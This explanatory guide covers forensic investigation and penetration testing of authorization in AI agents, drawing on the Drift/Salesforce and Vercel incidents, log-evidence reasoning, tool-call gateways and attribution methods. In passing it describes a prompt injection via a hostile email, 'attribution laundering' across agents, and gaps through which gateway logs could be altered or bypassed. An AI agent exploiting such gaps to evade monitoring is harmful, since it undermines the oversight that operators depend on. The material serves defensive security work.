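In August 2025 an attacker used stolen OAuth credentials belonging to Drift, Salesloft's chat agent. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Salesforce received valid credentials, so the attacker's calls looked like those of an approved integration. A Google researcher quoted by CyberScoop said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

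The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed reconstruction of an attack on its stored support cases. Its investigators had login records, network addresses, the names calling programs sent to identify themselves, and the requests made with the credential the attacker used. They established that the attacker first logged in on 12 August, spent several days examining how the company stored its support cases, and exported their text on 17 August. The export took just over three minutes. The attacker deleted the export job 24 seconds later, but other logs survived.

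The credential identified Drift even when the attacker was using it. Other details revealed the attacker, and the published warning signs include two network addresses and program names such as Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher. If the attacker had copied Drift's usual program name and worked through its normal network, their activity would have been much harder to distinguish from the real integration's.

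Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, six days after the export, not from these logs. It acknowledges in its report that logs of traffic between two outside services can be difficult to capture. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) advised affected customers to check the Drift connection user's activity, the Drift application's sign-ins and records of database queries. They also told customers to ask Salesforce for the attacker's specific queries, so a customer's own records might not have been enough.

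The attacker used the chat agent's credential without involving or misleading the agent, so this was not a confused deputy attack. The integration's access might count as excess scope if Drift didn't need to export every support case, but neither report states what access Drift needed.

#### One employee's "Allow All"

In the second incident, at least one employee of the web-hosting company Vercel had used a work account to sign up for an AI office product from Context.ai and had granted it "Allow All" permissions (The Hacker News, 2026). Context.ai said that an attacker appeared to have used a stolen token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's email and documents system. Vercel (2026) confirmed unauthorized access to some of its internal systems.

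The evidence was again split between Context.ai's systems, where the token was stolen, and Vercel's accounts, where its use could show up. Context.ai detected and blocked an intruder in March 2026, but Field Effect reports that the company did not conclude that tokens had probably been stolen until after a further investigation and information from Vercel.

Published timelines of such cases can also be wrong. The security company Trend Micro first dated the entry into the employee's account to late 2024 or early 2025, then changed the date to March 2026 in a later version. It marked both dates as confirmed. The difference affects which logs an investigator can expect to find. Google Workspace keeps its records of application access for six months. When Vercel announced the breach in April, those records would still have covered an entry in March, but not one more than a year earlier.

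### Why these cases don't give a rate

A case report can prove that a failure happens and explain the steps that lead to it. The two IBM tests showed that strict internal reviews don't reliably prevent old mistakes, and the repairs after the Black Hat research confirm that token managers confused users and agents. But the testers chose which products to examine, and nobody knows how many similar products they would have found to be safe. The sixteen vulnerable instances therefore can't be used to estimate the share of agents with the same flaws.

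Published incidents probably overrepresent failures that left good logs, so they are a poor guide to how often logs are missing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that incident reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. A company also has to notice an incident before it can report one, and Cloudflare needed a warning from its suppliers to notice its own. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Some of these organisations may have had agent incidents and recorded them as the work of an employee.

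## What can be tested or recovered when records are missing

If Dana's company keeps no authorization decision records, an authorized tester can still use an account with known permissions to ask the agent to delete a dummy customer, and see what happens. A few such tests can answer questions that the logs can't, and they are much safer than drawing conclusions from an empty log.

### Why a missing entry proves little

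Suppose the deletion of customer 12345 succeeded and the gateway's log has no entry for a permission check. There may have been no check, or a check may have allowed the deletion without being logged. The more often passed checks go unrecorded, the weaker the missing entry is as evidence that no check ran.

Let q be the proportion of passed checks that leave no entry. A check that never ran always leaves no entry. If the tester starts with even odds that no check ran, Bayes' rule gives:

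```text
P(no check | no entry) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × q) = 1 / (1 + q)
```

The figures in this table are illustrative, and the last column shows a tester who starts out fairly confident that the check exists:

| Logging | q | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only, apart from a few stray entries | 0.95 | 51% | 10.5% |
| Every decision, with 1% of entries lost | 0.01 | 99% | 92% |

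A missing entry is strong evidence in the complete log but almost worthless in the refusals-only log. Finding more missing entries may not help, because if a setting leaves out all permitted calls, twenty deletions without entries are no more informative than one.

Logging only refusals can satisfy a published standard. OWASP, a security non-profit, maintains the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of requirements for testing applications. In ASVS 4.0.3, *Log Processing* requires a system to be able to log every access decision, but the system has to log only the failed ones.

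A tester can estimate q with trial deletions. If the database lets a supervisor's test account delete dummy records but refuses Dana's, it probably checks requests from both accounts. The tester can make 100 permitted deletions from the supervisor's account and count the log entries. If all 100 appear, the loss rate is probably below 3%, and a later missing entry would raise the probability that no check ran from 50% to about 97%. If none appear, the log doesn't cover permitted calls, so its missing entries aren't evidence that a check was skipped.

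*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each recording point numbers its entries in order, so a jump from 4117 to 4119 reveals a lost entry. An unbroken sequence rules out this kind of loss, but some checks may never write entries, and some calls may have taken an unmonitored route.

### Controlled tests on Dana's agent

The tests below need dummy customer records, at least two test accounts and the company's written permission. The tester should first confirm each account's permissions in the database, then start a fresh session for every attempt and change one thing at a time. The tester should also keep a second dummy record as a control and leave it out of every request. If it disappears too, a scheduled job or another program may be deleting records.

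| Test | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same request from two accounts, only one of which may delete | Whether the user's permissions affect the result | Which component or credential made the difference |
| A marked record that only one account may read | Whether its contents reach the other account | How they got there |
| One scope removed | Whether the action depends on that scope | If the action still succeeds, whether another credential replaced the first or no component checks scopes |
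| Access withdrawn during a session | How long the old permission keeps working | Whether a token, a cache or a shared account kept it working |
| Direct call compared with the agent's call | Whether the agent's route adds authority or restrictions | Which component on that route is responsible |

#### Two accounts, one request

The tester sends the agent the same deletion request from Dana's test account and from a supervisor's, with identical dummy records. If both deletions succeed, Dana's lack of permission didn't stop hers. The agent may have used the shared account, or the database may have failed to check anyone's role.

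If only the supervisor's deletion succeeds, some component treats the two users differently. That component may be the model, because developers sometimes put the user's role in its instructions. The tester should therefore confirm that an enforcement point refused the other user's request before concluding that the company has a working check.

#### A marked record

To test for cross-user access without relying on logs, the tester puts a long random string in the notes of a record that only the supervisor may read, then asks the agent about that record from Dana's account. If the string appears in the reply, data has crossed from one user to another, because nobody could plausibly have guessed the string.

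The agent may have read the string from the database or remembered it from an earlier conversation. To tell which, the tester can run the test before the supervisor's account has asked the agent about the record, then repeat it with a new string after the supervisor has asked. If only the second string leaks, the likely cause is shared memory or a cache. A reply without the string doesn't prove that the agent never read the record, since the agent may have left the string out.

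#### Removing a scope

A tester can check whether a deletion depends on the token's delete scope by removing that scope from the token the tool server receives and then attempting the deletion. If the server refuses, its check works for this scope. If the deletion succeeds, either the server ignores scopes or the request took another route. The tester has to decode the new token's claims to confirm that the scope is gone, because the runtime may have kept the old token or requested the scope again after a refusal.

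The same method can identify which credential the agent uses at the database. Suppose the agent's deletions fail when the operator removes the delete permission from the shared account, and work again when the operator restores it. The deletions must then depend on the shared account's permission. This result can complete the test for a classic confused deputy without any log entries, because the tester already knows the initiating user, that user's permissions, the record involved and the outcome. The test should be run on a copy of the system, since everyone else's agent may use the same account.

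#### Withdrawing access during a session

The tester uses Dana's account to read a dummy record through the agent. The operator then withdraws Dana's read permission, and the tester asks for a different record after 1, 5, 15 and 60 minutes. Each request must be for a record the agent hasn't seen, so that it can't answer from the conversation.

If the agent succeeds 5 minutes after a user's permission is withdrawn but is refused at 15 minutes, the old permission stopped working somewhere between those times. Access that ends when the token expires suggests that the service relies on the token and doesn't look up the user's current permissions. Access that never ends suggests that the agent is using a shared account. Whether a delay is a flaw depends on the company's rule for how soon a withdrawal must take effect.

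#### With and without the agent

A tester can also call the service directly from Dana's account and compare the result with the agent's. Bishop Fox made its direct call in the help-desk exercise with MCP Inspector, a program for sending tool calls by hand. There are four possible combinations for Dana's deletion:

| Direct call | Through the agent | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Succeeds | The agent's route uses authority that Dana lacks |
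| Succeeds | Succeeds | The service doesn't enforce the rule, or the tester has the wrong permissions for Dana |
| Succeeds | Refused | Only the agent's route restricts her, so a direct call gets around the restriction |
| Refused | Refused | The tester found no flaw in this operation |

The top row strongly suggests a confused deputy but doesn't prove one. The agent may have reached the database through a different interface that lacks a check, and the tester also needs to know what permissions the agent's credential had. The two calls must also perform the same operation on equivalent records.

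### Did the model refuse, or did an enforcement point?

If an agent replies "I can't delete that customer," the reply doesn't show which component stopped the deletion. The model may have declined on its own, or a gateway may have blocked the call. In a demonstration of the tool-call gateway Aegis, the gateway blocked the call and the agent then explained the rejection in ordinary language.

A refusal by the model and a refusal by a gateway differ in the steps before the reply. The model normally refuses without proposing a tool call, while a gateway refusal leaves a proposed call and a decision, but the tool never starts. A refusal can also come after the tool starts. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a defence that examines a running tool's file and network requests. A forbidden request fails with an ordinary permission error, as if the tool itself lacked the permission.

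A permission error doesn't show which component blocked the request. In *AgentBouncer*, the agent adds a note to the tool's output when a language model acting as arbiter denies a request. That note is evidence that the arbiter refused. If there is no note, the tester should ask the operator which component returned the error.

If the trace shows no deletion call, the tester should send that call directly to the tool server with the agent's credential, where the rules of the assessment allow it. If the deletion succeeds, the record was protected only because the model didn't make the call, and it might make the call if the request were worded differently.

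#### How many attempts to make

Language models vary from run to run, so one refusal is weak evidence. If the agent proposes the forbidden call with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the tester needs:

| Chance of the call on each attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
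| 1% | 299 |

Twenty attempts without a deletion are compatible with a deletion rate of about 14%, so a report should give the number of attempts and the wording used, and not conclude that the agent "cannot" delete records. About 30 attempts per wording is a reasonable start for a destructive action, but more are needed if even a 1% rate would be serious. A single unauthorised deletion proves that the failure is possible.

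A difference in deletion counts between two accounts may be due to chance. Suppose the supervisor's account gets 8 deletions in 20 attempts and Dana's gets 2 in 20. If permissions made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. It is more informative to compare the outcomes of only those calls the agent proposed. If the enforcement points use fixed rules, a few calls from each account are usually enough to show whether permissions made a difference. If a language model decides which calls to allow, the same call has to be submitted to it several times, because its decisions may vary.

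The tester should also record the model's version and settings. Sardianos and colleagues warn that hosted models can change without notice. If one does, attempts made on different days may not test the same system.

### Adding records for the length of the assessment

If the existing logs are poor, the company can improve them before the tests begin. The easiest way is to turn on platform logs that are off by default. A tester can also place a temporary recording layer between the agent and its tools, but it can't recover anything that happened before it was installed.

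*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source layer of this kind. It works with 14 agent frameworks, and adding it to a Python agent can take as little as two lines of code. When the model proposes a tool call, the software pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a gateway. The gateway extracts all the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 attack patterns and applies the company's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

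| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 selected attacks | All blocked |
| 500 harmless calls | 6 false alarms (1.2%) |
| Delay over 1,000 calls | Median 8.3 milliseconds; 99% took no more than 23.1 |

The delay is small compared with the seconds a model may take to reply. The team chose attacks from known categories that its patterns were designed to catch, so the attack result is less impressive than it looks. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that new variants may get through. All six false alarms were legitimate database queries whose "or" condition resembled an injection attack.

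For Dana's deletion, the gateway's record might contain:

```text
agent_id:    support-agent
session_id:  sess_a1b2c3
tool_name:   delete_customer
arguments:   customer 12345
decision:    allow
```

Recording the arguments and the session is a clear improvement on a default trace. But "allow" means only that the call matched no attack pattern and broke no configured policy. The gateway has no information about Dana's role, and the sample records contain no user, credential or scope. Nian and colleagues include Aegis among their evidence in *Auditable Agents*, but concede that Aegis records the immediate executor and the session, not the full delegation chain. *Auditable Agents* and the Aegis paper share authors, so this isn't an independent evaluation.

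The record also misses any call made outside the instrumented software, such as a scheduled job that contacts the database directly. In the published code, the fingerprint that protects each entry against tampering covers the agent, the tool call and the time, but not the decision. If the full program works the same way, someone could change "block" to "allow" in a stored entry without breaking the chain.

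The gateway can also interfere with the tests. If it blocks a deletion, the call never reaches the database, so the tester learns nothing about the database's own check. The tester should therefore run the attempts first with the normal blocking rules, and then on a test copy with those rules relaxed.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a design that records more about identity. Its gateway sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session details to a policy engine, and logs every call with the decision and a trace identifier. The log would therefore include Dana's name and an authorization decision for permitted calls as well as refusals. The listed fields don't include the credential that the tool server uses at the database, so the tester would have to add that credential's identifier.

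Speed is a poor reason to leave permitted calls out of the records. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes tool controls built into an operating system, reports that writing a tamper-evident record of each decision took 0.73 microseconds. Storage and privacy are better reasons, but a short assessment with dummy customers largely avoids both problems.

### Recovering evidence afterwards

If nobody kept the right records of an action, some techniques can still extract information from what remains, though the two most ambitious depend on preparations made before the incident.

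#### Finding which agent wrote a text

Suppose three of the company's agents contributed to a report, and someone copied the finished text into an email without their names. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, developed implicit execution tracing to identify who wrote which part. It has three steps:

1. Before the agents start work, each gets a secret key, and an auditor keeps a register of the keys.
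2. As an agent writes, its key slightly changes the probabilities of the next words or word fragments, called tokens. Readers shouldn't notice the difference.
3. Later, the auditor slides a window of 64 tokens over the text, scores each window against every key and looks for places where the best match changes.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that guessed from the text alone scored below 33%. Other watermarking methods scored roughly 74% to 84%, so the advantage over them was sometimes small.

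A second experiment tested whether the agent at fault could be identified from records of failed tasks. With all agent identifiers removed, implicit execution tracing led to the right agent in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases, depending on the procedure, compared with 0% to 4.17% for the baselines. This task is harder than the one measured by the token scores, and even with the names intact, the same procedures found the right agent only 33% to 54% of the time. Without identifiers, the method is wrong in more than three quarters of cases, so it can suggest where to investigate but can't support a finding against a particular agent.

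Later editing weakens the signal. Replacing a tenth of the text segments with unmarked text lowered token accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. Nian and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the marks. The method also requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, which customers of a hosted model often lack.

In Dana's case, the technique could at best show that the support agent, not a billing agent, wrote a surviving summary of the deletion. It can't show whose credential the database accepted or whether anyone checked her permissions. The tool call itself is probably too short to analyse, because a tool name and a customer number fill only a small part of a 64-token window.

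#### Finding where an action came from

If the agent's conversation and tool results survive, a different method can search them for the origin of an action. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes software that starts from a specific question, such as which policy supported a cancellation or where a reservation number came from, and uses small open models to rank the earlier steps. It needs no access to the model that acted.

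This would suit the injection that put customer 67890's address in a reply to customer 12345. An investigator could ask where the number 67890 came from, and the software should rank the hostile email highly. On a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built for this task, their full system found the correct source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for the best competing model.

More than a third of the answers were wrong, and even a correct answer only identifies a source in the visible history, without showing what happened inside the model. The result is a lead that the investigator still needs to check by reading the email. The method doesn't cover credentials or permissions, which are usually missing from the conversation.

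#### Replaying the run

Sardianos and colleagues propose rerunning the recorded task with one agent suppressed to see whether the harm still occurs. The runtime must have saved the model's version and settings and every tool's response. The replay uses those saved responses instead of calling the tools, so it doesn't repeat actions such as deletions. Because results vary between replays, the investigator runs several and reports a range.

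Replaying can fail to show which agent was responsible when agents are interchangeable. Suppose two copies of Dana's agent share a queue, and the first deletes customer 12345. If the investigator suppresses the first copy in the replay, the second deletes the record instead, so neither copy appears to have mattered. An attacker could exploit this by spreading a harmful task over many agents, which the paper calls attribution laundering.

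It proposes a measure to detect the pattern. Let v(X) be the reduction in the probability of harm when the investigator suppresses X:

```text
ρ = (v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent)) / v(all agents)
```

Suppressing either of the two copies alone does not prevent the deletion, but suppressing both does, so ρ = (1 − 0 − 0) / 1 = 1. If one agent plans the deletion and another carries it out, suppressing either is enough to prevent it, so ρ = (1 − 1 − 1) / 1 = −1. A value near 1 means that the agents caused the harm as a group. To identify the copy that acted, the investigator suppresses the first copy again while keeping the second idle, as it was in the real run. The record now survives, which shows that the first copy deleted it.

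The paper also limits what an investigator may claim from each kind of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account based on the trace | A hypothesis only |
| E1 | A sealed record with proof that it is unaltered and complete | What the record contains |
| E2 | E1, plus replays with a stated range of error | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus independent records from separately controlled systems | Which person or organisation was behind it |

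Without sealed records made in advance, every finding stays at E0. That seems too strict for penetration testing, where a tester who repeatedly deletes dummy records from a read-only account has good evidence even without a sealed log. But it is a sensible warning for past incidents, where an investigator who names Dana based on one shared log could blame the wrong person. The paper presents an architecture, not a working system, so nobody has yet shown that investigators can apply its measures and tiers reliably. It also doesn't list the credential or the user's permissions among the things to capture.

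### How to word the finding

Three phrases cover most results, provided the tester uses them consistently.

*Confirmed* means the evidence establishes every condition of the finding. A confirmed finding might read: "Confirmed: the test account may read customers but not delete them. Through the agent, it deleted a dummy customer in 5 of 5 attempts. The database refused the same deletion when the test account called it directly. The agent's deletions failed while the shared account lacked delete permission." This example includes the comparison as well as the result, so a reader can repeat the test.

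*Consistent with* means that the evidence fits both the finding and another explanation, which the report should name. For example, a report might say, "The deletion of customer 12345 is consistent with a confused deputy. It is also consistent with Dana having had the supervisor's role that day, which we can't rule out because the company keeps no dated history of roles." Without the second sentence, many readers would take "consistent with" as a cautious way of saying "confirmed".

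*Not determinable from the evidence supplied* means a necessary fact is missing. The report should identify the fact and who might have it: "Whether any component checked Dana's permissions is not determinable from the evidence supplied. The gateway's log contains only refusals. The policy engine's log may contain the decision." The word "supplied" matters because a cloud provider or another department may still have the record.

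Reproducing a flaw today doesn't by itself confirm the cause of an earlier incident. If the tester deletes dummy records in December, that confirms the flaw exists then, but the company may have changed its roles, software or model since Dana's deletion in August. Unless configuration records show that the relevant parts were the same in August, the test result is only consistent with the flaw having caused Dana's deletion.

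Failed searches need similar care. Sardianos and colleagues would report that a search found no cause within its stated limits, and would never treat that result as exoneration. A tester can likewise write "30 attempts produced no unauthorised deletion" and then list the accounts and wordings used.

#### When missing records are a finding

A tester who didn't receive a record should first find out why. The system may never have created it, someone may have deleted it, or the client may not have provided it. If the client withheld an existing log, the report should describe that as a limit of the assessment in its account of the scope. If the system never created a record that the company's policy, a contract or an agreed standard required, its absence is itself a finding.

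OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021), part of its list of the ten most important application risks, counts it as a failure when a system doesn't log events such as logins, failed logins and high-value transactions. The 2025 text, in a copy on myctrl.tools, adds inconsistent logging, such as recording successful logins but not failed ones. An agent's deletion of a customer is arguably as important as these events, but a tester will have a stronger case if the company's own rules treat it that way.

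OWASP's ASVS has specific requirements for logging authorization decisions, but they depend on the version. Under version 4.0.3, logging only refusals can be enough. OWASP has since replaced that version with 5.0, where the requirement to check is 16.3.2. The report should quote the version the client agreed to, because a missing entry for a permitted call may breach one version and not another.

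Under OWASP's *V16*, the logging chapter of version 5.0, applications should also send logs only to the files and services in a documented inventory. Asking for that inventory first is a quick way to learn which records should exist. The chapter permits session tokens in logs only in hashed or masked form. It leaves the details of each event to other guidance, including OWASP's *Logging Vocabulary Cheat Sheet*, which lists standard names for security events.

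When the client cooperates, a tester can check logging by causing one permitted call and one refusal at known times, then asking the operator for both log entries. Older ASVS text, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *Control Objective*, is too pessimistic for such cases because it describes logging requirements as unsuitable for penetration testing and tells testers to rely on interviews, screenshots or assertions. An interview is still useful for finding out how long the company keeps the entries and who can alter them.

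The report should name the specific weakness, because MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that its category for OWASP's logging failures isn't itself a weakness. CWE-778 (insufficient logging) fits an event that left no entry, and CWE-223 (omission of security-relevant information) fits an entry that leaves out the user or the decision.

The report should also distinguish a logging failure from a suspected missing check. For Dana's company, it could say: "The gateway does not record permitted deletions, although the company's logging policy requires it. The operator confirmed this, and none of 20 permitted test deletions produced an entry. This does not show that the gateway failed to check permissions." The company can then fix the log without first determining whether the check ran.
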